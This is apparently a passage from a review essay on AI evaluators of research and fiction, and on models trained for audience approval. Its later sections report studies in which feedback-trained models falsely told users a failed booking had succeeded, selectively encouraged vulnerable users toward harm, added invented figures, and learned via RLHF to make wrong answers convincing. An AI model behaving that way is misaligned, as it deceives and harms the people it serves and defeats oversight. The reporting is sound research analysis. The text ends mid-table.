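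These results count against the simplest suspicion, that an AI quality score is just a citation forecast. If the scores were related to expert judgement only through the citations each paper received, they couldn't track that judgement better than the citations do. But citation counts also depend on luck, so a model that accurately estimated how citable a paper was could avoid some of that noise and track expert judgement better than the actual count does.

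Popularity could also affect comparisons that use departmental averages as the measure of quality. Every article from a department gets the same score, so these comparisons can't show whether a model picks out the department's better papers. Averaging also probably makes the measured correlation lower than the true correlation with article quality. Earlier tests suggest that ChatGPT can rarely identify an article's department, but it might still give higher scores to topics and styles that it learned are common in highly regarded departments.

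*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using private ratings of 58 individual articles from one department. Scores from three models had moderate positive correlations with the ratings, whether the models read the full text or only the title and abstract. The researchers therefore call the scores a guess rather than an evaluation. An abstract shows a paper's topic, method, claims and style, but readers can't check from it whether the analysis is sound. Some of those clues may be good evidence of merit, but they could also let fashion influence the scores.

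*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recommendations from H1 Connect, where invited biomedical researchers recommend articles they find noteworthy. After training on examples, the best model was more than 80 per cent accurate at distinguishing articles with at least three recommendations from articles in the same journal issues with none. No model reached 50 per cent accuracy at telling whether an expert had rated an article good, very good or exceptional, a task on which guessing would be right a third of the time.

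An article can collect three recommendations only if three experts have noticed it, so the first task partly rewards a model for recognising what gets attention. In the second task, every article had exactly one recommendation, which removes most of that advantage. The models' outputs correlated with citation indicators at up to 0.63 in the first task and up to 0.45 in the second. The second task also required finer distinctions, which are harder to make, so attention can't explain the whole drop in accuracy.

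### Favoured topics and methods

In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 life-science journals. Words about viruses, genes and cells were more common in the higher-scoring half, and words about questionnaires, hospitals and students in the lower-scoring half. The word "novel" appeared in 12 per cent of the abstracts that GPT-OSS scored above the median and 6 per cent of those below it. Some of these differences also appeared within single journals, so differences between journals can't explain them all.

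A preference for genetics over student surveys could reflect merit, and there were no human scores to check it against. But the two models also disagreed systematically, with GPT-OSS giving relatively higher scores to research on viruses and Gemma to research on machine learning. Both sets of scores can't be right about the relative quality of those topics, so at least one model is biased.

GPT-OSS gave articles about Covid-19 and health some of the lowest scores, even though the articles date from 2020 to 2023, when Covid-19 was one of the busiest topics in medicine. This suggests that its bias is not simply towards fashionable topics. The low scores may reflect the hurry in which researchers wrote many of those papers, or the model may just favour laboratory work over surveys of patients and the public.

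In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for similar preferences inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity using only a few of its thousands of features at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea. Researchers interpret a feature by examining the texts that activate it and sometimes by fixing its strength and observing how the model's writing changes.

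The researchers had Gemma summarise computer-science papers in three sentences each and recorded which of its features were active. A simple program used these features to predict whether a paper was in the top or bottom quarter for citations, with an average accuracy of 68 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The useful features included one for surveys and literature reviews and others for the names of technologies such as big data and cloud computing. Accuracy was about 75 per cent for journal rank, where the useful features included those for particular research fields and for methods such as randomised trials.

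McCoubrey and colleagues describe these as features of scientific quality, but they measured quality only by citations and journal rank, and they never asked Gemma to judge a paper. Their results show that the model represents information that helps predict popularity, as any model that understands the text probably would. Researchers could test whether a quality judge uses that information by suppressing the feature for popular technologies while the model scores papers, then checking whether papers on those technologies receive lower scores.

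### Separating a popularity bias from merit

*Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT's quality scores rose with citation counts in every field it tested. Experts' REF scores also rise with citations, so we would expect the same pattern from a judge that recognised quality. It would be evidence of bias if the judge scored popular works higher than less popular works of equal merit.

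A common way to look for such a link is partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities vary together when a third is held constant. The method works badly if the measure of merit is imperfect. For example, if an unbiased judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with true merit, and citations correlate at 0.5 with merit, the judge's scores will correlate at 0.30 with citations, entirely because of merit. If human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.7 with merit, holding those scores constant still leaves a correlation of 0.18 between the judge's scores and citations, which an investigator could mistake for a popularity bias.

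Huang and Zhou made this calculation for LLM judges in their study of ICLR 2025. They compared several ways of using a model to score papers. In direct rating, the model scores one paper at a time, and in group rating it scores five together. The Elo method, borrowed from chess, ranks papers by comparing many pairs. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o mini, an older model, working from abstracts.

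| Method | With reviewers' scores, 232 papers | With reviewers' scores, 126 cited papers | With citations, same 126 papers | With citations, reviewers' scores held constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rating | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Elo | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Group rating | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The best method varied with the sample, the target and which of the three models was used. Direct rating was narrowly ahead on the full set, Elo on the smaller one, and group rating when the target was citations. Human reviewers' scores tracked citations better than any of the methods.

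The last column gives little evidence of a popularity bias in direct rating or Elo, since reviewers' imperfect judgment could explain the remaining link with citations. But group rating scores matched citations better than they matched reviewers' scores, even though the model was told to judge quality, and most of the link with citations remained when reviewers' scores were held constant. Seeing five abstracts together may make a fashionable topic stand out, or it may reveal merit that the reviewers missed. With only 126 papers, the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 is also less than two standard errors.

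The scoring procedure also affects whether scores can be used for decisions. Direct rating gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 8, so with a pass mark of 6 it rejected only 4 per cent of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Elo rejected 66 per cent of them. Most of this gap came from where the scores fell on the scale. When Huang and Zhou ran the methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each cut-off to reject the correct share of papers, direct rating did slightly better than Elo.

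Another approach is to compare how a single feature of the papers relates to the AI judge's scores, experts' scores and citations. A feature that raises the judge's scores and citations but not experts' scores would suggest a popularity bias. One that raises only the judge's scores would suggest a quirk of the model. If a feature raises both the judge's and experts' scores, it may well be connected with merit, although experts and models can share a bias.

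The study closest to this design is Kousha and Thelwall's (2026) *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, which covered 99,277 REF articles but examined style, not popularity. They estimated each abstract's reading difficulty from the length of its words and sentences. In a sample of 500 clinical-medicine articles, difficulty correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with expert scores. Across the full dataset, more difficult abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 fields, but significantly higher departmental expert scores in only nine. In several biomedical and physical sciences, difficulty's correlation with citations was weaker and usually negative.

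The model's higher scores for difficult prose therefore seem to come from the model itself, and predicting an audience's reaction wouldn't explain them. Thelwall alone estimated the expert scores in the smaller sample, and random error in those scores would lower their correlation with difficulty. But that error could produce the whole gap only if the scores' reliability were about 0.14, and Huang and Zhou estimate 0.33 for a single ICLR reviewer.

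These correlations can't show that difficult wording caused the higher scores, because difficult abstracts may also describe different research. Rewriting an abstract can test the effect of wording because the research stays the same. Huang and Zhou describe an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which automated rewriting, mostly of style and with no new results, raised AI reviewers' scores for 60 papers.

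Researchers can't change a paper's topic without changing the paper, but because topics go out of fashion, they could test for the effect of popularity by having versions of a model trained up to different dates score the same old papers. If the later version gave lower scores to papers on a topic that had gone out of fashion, the drop could reflect the topic's lost popularity, since the papers themselves hadn't changed. However, the later version might also have learned that some of the findings were wrong.

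## Evaluators trained on citations and upvotes

A model told to judge quality may accidentally learn to favour popular work. Some developers deliberately train models to do this, because millions of citations and votes already exist and expert judgments are scarce. Two such evaluators, one for research papers and one for short stories, predict reactions well. People have also used both to judge merit, but it is much less clear whether they can do that.

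### Learning to predict citations

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge, a family of language models that use the titles and abstracts of two papers to predict which has more citations. They formed 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted up to the end of 2024. The papers in a pair come from the same narrow subject category and about the same date, because otherwise the counts would largely reflect field size and paper age. The counts also had to differ by at least 8 and by at least 30 per cent of the larger one, so a pair with 100 and 75 citations doesn't qualify. About 83 per cent of the pairs come from physics.

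For each pair, the model wrote eight answers, each with some reasoning followed by the letter A or B. An answer with the right letter earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0. The training procedure subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each one and divided by their standard deviation. It then made answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If six of the eight are right, each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair. The reasoning affects the reward only through the letter it leads to.

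Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the larger count. They showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the more cited paper both times. The best version of Scientific Judge, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7 per cent, up from 69.7 per cent before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI has since replaced, scored 81.6 per cent without any training on the task. That difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance. Scientific Judge did better in physics and mathematics, while GPT-5.4 did better in computer science.

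The strict scoring rule inflates some of the improvements. A model that always picked the first paper would score zero, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent. The smallest model scored 5.3 per cent before training and 61.9 per cent afterwards, so part of its gain must have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders. The wide gaps also mean the test contains few close calls, which an editor choosing among good submissions would face all the time.

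### Controls for memory, authors and topics

A language model may have read an older paper's citation count. In one published example, Scientific Judge picks a paper on the software library Open3D partly because it "has been cited over 10,000 times". The model isn't forecasting from the abstract there, whether it remembered that figure or made it up. Tong and colleagues therefore also tested it on pairs of papers from 2025, along with several other sets. The table shows the results for the Qwen3-30B version.

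| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Accuracy was 81.4 per cent on the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the underlying model's release, so memory of citation counts can't explain most of the result. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026 and cover at most about 18 months, but Tong and colleagues are interested in long-term impact. A paper whose importance takes a decade to emerge would count as the loser, a problem they acknowledge.

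Scientific Judge isn't given authors' names, but a famous group's work might be identifiable from the abstract. To check this, the researchers collected 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer-science author, a narrow subject and a publication quarter. They matched another 245 pairs by how close their titles and abstracts were in meaning. Training improved accuracy on these sets by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points for both sizes of Qwen3, so the models had learned more than which groups and broad topics attract citations. The controls don't equalise exposure, however, since the same academic may write one paper with a well-known company and another with a student.

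### Agreement with reviewers and with the public

Scientific Judge also did well on two measures it was not trained on. It picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5 per cent of ICLR pairs, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3 per cent of another set of pairs. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned transferable patterns of scientific judgment. The ICLR result in particular looks like evidence that it can judge merit.

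The ICLR pairs were unusually easy, though. The researchers removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, kept the top and bottom 10 per cent by rating, and paired high with low. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. With gaps that wide, even a weak correlation between citations and review scores produces high accuracy. The NeurIPS figures discussed earlier suggest a correlation of about 0.3 across all submissions, or 0.4 after correcting for noisy scores. If both measures follow bell curves, picking the more cited paper in each pair would match the reviewers' ranking about 78 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and 86 per cent at 0.4. A model that predicted citations perfectly, without assessing merit, could thus come close to 88.5 per cent.

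Scientific Judge may not have been predicting citations in this test. In the one ICLR example that Tong and colleagues print, its reasoning starts from the question of which paper the conference is more likely to accept. If the prompt asked about acceptance, the model could draw on what it already knew about ICLR's preferences. It was right 76.8 per cent of the time even before citation training.

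The attention test doesn't separate merit from popularity either. It uses scores from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions in news, social media, policy documents, patents and blogs. A popularity forecaster should do well on it, but so should a merit judge if better papers get more attention. To tell the two apart, researchers would need pairs in which reviewers preferred one paper and later authors cited the other more, because a merit judge would usually pick the reviewers' choice over the more cited paper that a popularity forecaster would pick. Tong and colleagues report no results for such pairs.

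Some of Scientific Judge's written reasoning is plainly about popularity. Comparing Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on extracting information from text, it called the paper "a strong research contribution" but chose the report, citing Google's "brand power". In another pair, it described a paper on formal verification as rigorous and valuable but chose a report on a new language model because more people would discuss it. Both predictions were correct. The written reasoning may not show what determined the answers, but in both cases it acknowledges merit and then bases the choice on popularity, which is appropriate for a forecast.

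Citation totals also combine the preferences of many researchers who may disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to compare proposals, and used 15 comparisons from each to learn their tastes. The paper's system rates every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality, then learns how much each researcher cares about each one. When one proposal was better than another on some criteria and worse on others, some researchers disagreed about which they preferred. A citation forecaster would give all seven the same answer. That answer may suit a funder who wants broad influence, but it is less useful to a researcher deciding what to work on.

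### Training a model to propose citable ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of Scientific Judge, with 77.3 per cent accuracy on the main test, as a reward model to train Scientific Thinker. This second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper, Scientific Thinker wrote eight ideas, and the judge compared all 28 pairs. Each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. The training set contained 4,000 papers from January to July 2025.

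The researchers then compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, using 200 papers from the same period and 200 later ones. On the first set, the larger version of Scientific Thinker won 81.5 per cent of the comparisons. To measure the effect of the citation training, they repeated the process with Scientific Judge replaced by the untrained Qwen3 model it was built from, and the resulting ideas won 73.0 per cent. On the later papers, the figures were 83.0 per cent with Scientific Judge and 70.5 per cent with the untrained model.

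Citation training probably helped, since the advantage appears in both sets and is unlikely to be due to chance over all 400 papers. But an even contest would give 50 per cent, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement on the first set came from training Scientific Thinker using a judge that had not been trained on the citation data.

Language models also decided which idea won each comparison. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each predicted which idea would have more citations, as the judge had done during training, and the majority vote decided the result. To support this method, Tong and colleagues report that the three models together were correct on 84.4 per cent of real pairs in the main citation test. That accuracy may not carry over to ideas from a model trained to win such comparisons, for the same reasons that over-optimised reward models are unreliable.

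Each idea consists of a title and an abstract that reads as though the research were finished. One abstract contains favourable results for a financial system called MarketFlow, although nobody had built the system or run the experiments. The model also wrote abstracts in this style before its training. The reasons the three models gave for preferring Scientific Thinker's ideas included one idea being "better-branded" and another fitting current trends. Those are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they don't indicate whether an idea would work.

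In a separate comparison, Scientific Thinker won an average of 54.2 per cent of contests against ideas by GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3 per cent before training. The same three models served as the panel, so in every contest one of them was judging its own idea. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally and suggest carrying out some of them. That would be slow, but the rest of the evaluation depends on language models' judgements of abstracts.

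### Stories and upvotes

For fiction, Fein and colleagues used votes from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts in the same way. They discarded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25 per cent. They then corrected for length and timing, which could affect the results regardless of the writing's quality. To correct for timing, they kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later.

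In the remaining pairs, the longer story had more votes 65.25 per cent of the time, so a program could have been right that often by always choosing the longer story. The researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until, for any given difference, the story with more votes was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing, and all the test stories dated from 2023 or later.

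Fein and colleagues tested the corrections by training a small Llama model on less carefully filtered data. Without the timing rule, its accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at 65 per cent. With the timing rule but no length balancing, it reached 70 per cent and usually chose the longer story. Both training sets were far larger than LitBench's, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, so the quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. However, the test pairs had been corrected in the same way as LitBench's training pairs, which gives a model trained on corrected data an advantage. The experiment also can't show that merit is what distinguishes the winners that remain after the corrections.

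The timing rule may also introduce a bias. It keeps only pairs in which the winner is the later story, so any trait that late stories share will help predict the winner. For example, writers who post late may have spent longer on their drafts, or have read the earlier replies and avoided repeating them. Length balancing removes length as a predictor but leaves the other traits. Researchers could test for the bias by checking whether the trained model's scores predict which of two stories with equal votes appeared later.

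The best trained models matched the votes in 78 per cent of test pairs. The best zero-shot judge of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73 per cent, and small open models mostly scored between 56 and 60 per cent zero-shot. GPT-5.4's result on citations suggests that newer general models may have narrowed the gap. Having a trained evaluator write an explanation before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent, possibly because explaining steers the model towards qualities that are easy to name, while readers vote for a joke or a surprise. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, and the losers often felt dry or confusing. Grammatical mistakes didn't generally distinguish the losers.

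Fein and colleagues also checked their evaluator against people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the evaluator picked the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 online workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They preferred the story the evaluator had picked as best 57 per cent of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

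This result is weaker than it may seem, because the evaluator's scores for the best and worst of 64 stories should be very far apart, by about 4.7 standard deviations under the bell-curve model used earlier. If readers still chose the higher-scored story only 58 per cent of the time (leaving out undecided answers), the correlation between the score and a single reader's liking is about 0.06. Individual readers' tastes vary, and 64 stories by similar models may all be about equally good, so the evaluator probably does better on human writing. But the study gives little reason to trust it to choose among AI-written stories, which is where developers would most like to use it. The online workers were also reporting their own preferences, so even close agreement with the evaluator would not have shown that experts would call the chosen stories better.

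### Readers' votes and experts' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, took their labels from edits instead of votes. A skilled writer's revision of a passage implies that the new version is better than the old one. They trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on such preferences. It reached 74 per cent accuracy on their own benchmark, and they checked it in a study with nine professional writers.

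An edit gives a cleaner comparison than a vote. Both versions usually tell the same story, and neither had a better place on a web page, so the label reflects what the editor changed. An edit is also a more considered reaction, from someone closer to one of Hume's qualified judges. But edits mostly reveal faults that an editor can fix. A model trained on them may learn to recognise clichés and clumsy sentences without learning what makes a story worth telling. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that their method makes AI writing less idiosyncratic but still far from expert quality.

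*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measures literary quality with the Writing Quality Reward Model and excludes r/WritingPrompts because it is a platform for lay writers. Less predictable continuations of a story scored slightly higher, with average rank correlations of 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for AI writing. Murugadoss and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's ratings sometimes rose with the predictability of the text. Sui's correlations are tiny and the two studies used different texts, so the contrast only weakly suggests that evaluators trained on experts' edits favour different writing from evaluators that follow ordinary raters.

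The accuracies of 78 and 74 per cent don't show which evaluator is better, because they were measured on different pairs with different kinds of label. *EnGRICH* (2026) comes closer to a common test by running the same judges on LitBench and on 1,959 pairs from Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark. But those pairs come from LM Arena, a website where the public votes between AI answers, so this doesn't compare readers with experts either. None of the studies discussed here makes a direct comparison, which would score the same stories with both evaluators and ask experts about the pairs on which the evaluators disagree.

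### Upvote forecasts reported as creativity

In November 2026, Ling and colleagues used an upvote forecaster to support a claim about creativity. Their paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They told a model to be sycophantic, collected 400 of its replies, and then trained it to make such replies less likely without that instruction. Flattering openings such as "You are absolutely right!" dominated the training at first, so their method, p-NPO, gives less weight to the start of each reply. p-NPO made two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, noticeably less sycophantic.

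Ling and colleagues also argue that the treatment makes models more creative. One piece of evidence is a "creativity win rate" against the original model, 88.2 per cent for Llama and 70.45 per cent for Qwen. They trained a small language model on LitBench's pairs and had it compare stories by the treated and original models, using a prompt that matched the longest of Fein and colleagues' upvote templates almost word for word. "Predicted upvote win rate" would be an accurate name.

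For the paper's second measure of story quality, which is closer to a merit target, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the stories against the written criteria of the Creative Writing v3 benchmark. The table compares the two measures for three ordinary training methods and three unlearning methods. On the Creative Writing v3 criteria, the original Llama model scored 40.20 and the original Qwen model 31.06.

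| Method | Llama, predicted upvote win rate (%) | Llama, rubric score | Qwen, predicted upvote win rate (%) | Qwen, rubric score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.70 | 30.47 | 45.15 | 22.32 |
| DPO | 48.90 | 34.19 | 50.20 | 20.67 |
| SPIN | 48.35 | 34.22 | 48.20 | 21.05 |
| NPO | 68.75 | 42.56 | 57.25 | 34.14 |
| SimNPO | 83.70 | 41.14 | 61.60 | 33.56 |
| p-NPO | 88.20 | 41.99 | 70.45 | 34.23 |

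Both measures favour the unlearning methods over the ordinary ones, but they differ on which unlearning method is best for Llama. On predicted upvotes, p-NPO has a win rate of 88.20 per cent, against 68.75 for NPO. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those win rates imply that p-NPO's stories would beat NPO's about 77 per cent of the time. On the rubric, NPO is slightly ahead, at 42.56 against 41.99. Ling and colleagues don't test whether that difference is more than noise, so it isn't good evidence that NPO is better. But the rubric scores don't support the large advantage that p-NPO has in predicted upvotes.

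The measures also differ on how much the stories changed. DPO lowered Qwen's rubric score by about ten points, a third of the original, yet the upvote forecaster picked stories from before and after DPO about equally often. For Llama, p-NPO raised the rubric score by less than two points, but the forecaster picked the p-NPO stories nearly nine times out of ten. The rubric judge is a language model with its own biases, so the forecaster isn't necessarily the one in error. Only human ratings of the stories could show which is more accurate, and the paper has none.

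Fein and colleagues' check with online workers can be used to estimate roughly what readers would prefer. In that check, the larger LitBench model agreed with a reader 58 per cent of the time on AI-written stories. If Ling and colleagues' forecaster agrees with readers equally often, a predicted win rate of 88.2 per cent would correspond to readers preferring p-NPO's stories about 56 per cent of the time, and NPO's 68.75 per cent would correspond to about 53 per cent. Agreement may be higher here, because the stories come from models that differ more. Even so, we should not assume that 88.2 per cent of readers would find the new stories more creative, or that readers would do so in 88.2 per cent of cases.

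Ling and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and creativity across 30 saved versions of the Llama model. Creativity here again means the predicted upvote win rate, so the finding is that predicted upvotes rose as sycophancy fell. The saved versions come from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link.

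Their third measure, the Divergent Association Task, has a model list ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible and scores the average distance between them. A control version of Llama, trained on different unlearning data, got the highest score in the paper, 87.24. Its stories won only 4.5 per cent of the upvote comparisons and scored 20.27 on the rubric, half the original model's score. A model can therefore be very good at naming unrelated nouns but very bad at writing stories, and labelling either result "creativity" would mislead readers about the other.

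Reddit votes were relabelled in stages. Fein and colleagues treated them as human preferences about creative writing, and Ling and colleagues then called forecasts of those preferences creativity. There is some support for treating votes as preferences, and Fein and colleagues discuss the limits, including Reddit's disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged users and the social motives behind upvotes. Ling and colleagues don't repeat those warnings beside their win rates, and their upvote prompt is in an appendix. A developer who read only the abstract might choose p-NPO over NPO to get more creative stories. That would be substitution, because the choice would rest on predicted votes.

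Researchers can test whether a score measures the quality it is named for. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examines whether scores from the Writing Quality Reward Model predict human annotators' judgments of creativity, and separately considers whether a passage makes sense in context. Ling and colleagues could have tested the upvote forecaster in the same way by showing people a few hundred pairs of stories, one from NPO and one from p-NPO, and asking which story in each pair was more creative.

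## Models optimised for audience approval

Ling and colleagues used their upvote forecaster only to compare models they had already trained. Developers can also train a model to win approval, as Tong and colleagues did when they rewarded Scientific Thinker for predicted citations. This training makes the model write to suit its audience, and several studies have measured what else the training changes.

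### Training on simulated readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

The audience was 20 readers simulated by the language model GPT-4o mini from short biographies. Some were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader saw two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote some thoughts about them and chose one message.

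El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the message that most readers chose, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In text feedback, they added a second task, training the model to predict what each of the 20 readers thought. Readers' comments might show which part of a pitch worked, which a choice alone doesn't show.

They measured success by the excess win rate, which is the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version, minus 50 points. They checked for harm with probes, which are yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered about each message. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether the message contained figures that the source didn't. For populism, it checked for phrases such as "take back". Two other probes covered misleading sales claims and encouragement of unsafe acts. The table shows the results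 of text feedback on 1,024 new sources per task.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: excess win rate | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Misleading pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: excess win rate | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Statements with populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Statements with figures not in the source | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: excess win rate | +7.5 | +2.4 |
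| Posts with figures not in the source | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The number of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts also became more popular with the readers.

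Small baselines make the other percentages look large too. Qwen's 40 per cent rise in misleading pitches amounts to about four pitches. El and Zou's margins of error come from running the probe three times, so they don't cover chance differences in what the models wrote. A rough calculation that treats the messages before and after training as separate samples puts Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media at about four standard errors and Llama's fall at about two. The other eight changes are all below two standard errors, but all eight are increases, which would be unlikely if training had no effect.

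The disinformation probe is also an imperfect measure of disinformation. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. But the probe would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false statement that contained no number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more often. Populist language and misleading pitches again increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The harm therefore depends on the audience the model is optimised for, as well as on the model.

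To check the simulation against people, the researchers showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated readers' 55.9 per cent. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair. If the trained pitch's appeal varied between products with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error would be about six points instead of three, and the result would be barely distinguishable from an even split. The check also covers only sales, where training had little effect on the measured harm.

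### Three reasons for misplaced approval

Approval can rise without quality improving for three reasons. First, the audience may be unable to see a fault. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as silicone, and a reader who had only the pitch couldn't have known that the product description didn't mention this. Second, the audience may see the fault and like it, as some voters enjoy an attack on the other party. Third, the model may have exploited errors in the forecast, so that its output scores well with the simulated readers or the reward model but doesn't please real people. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation.

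Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing the outputs to real people, first on their own and then with the relevant facts. If predicted approval rises but people's actual approval does not, the forecaster is wrong, and fresh labels may correct it. If actual approval rises but the increase disappears once people have the facts, the developer needs better-informed raters. If the increase remains, people like what the model is doing, and more accurate feedback will only reinforce it. The developer then needs a standard other than approval to decide whether the behaviour is a fault.

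El and Zou's participants preferred the trained pitches, so the gain in sales probably wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o mini. Nobody asked the participants to choose again after seeing the original product descriptions, so the experiment can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

### Learning from users' thumbs

Chatbot companies can collect feedback from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. This feedback is free and reflects what customers want, at least at that moment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what might happen if a company trained on it. They had a small Llama model talk to simulated users, trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model. The model behaved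 almost entirely well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings to replies that admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Letting users see the error message would probably fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the second, because those users could see the encouragement and liked it.

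Most people might give a chatbot better feedback than that, so Williams and colleagues next made only some users in the second setting reward encouragement. Those users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the profiles didn't mention gullibility. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average rating, so better forecasts of each user's reaction would make the problem worse.

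Such behaviour is hard to detect. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users, and the model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, sometimes improved the test scores but did little to change how the model treated vulnerable users. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely reporting success and started talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

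The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. In one of their four settings, which they describe as unrealistic, users who take a harmful action always enjoy it. The results show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many users would. Hired raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

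### The dispute over misled raters

Hired raters can still be fooled as a group. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to score well with a reward model built from people's judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a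 public website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before and after (%) | Raters' errors before and after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
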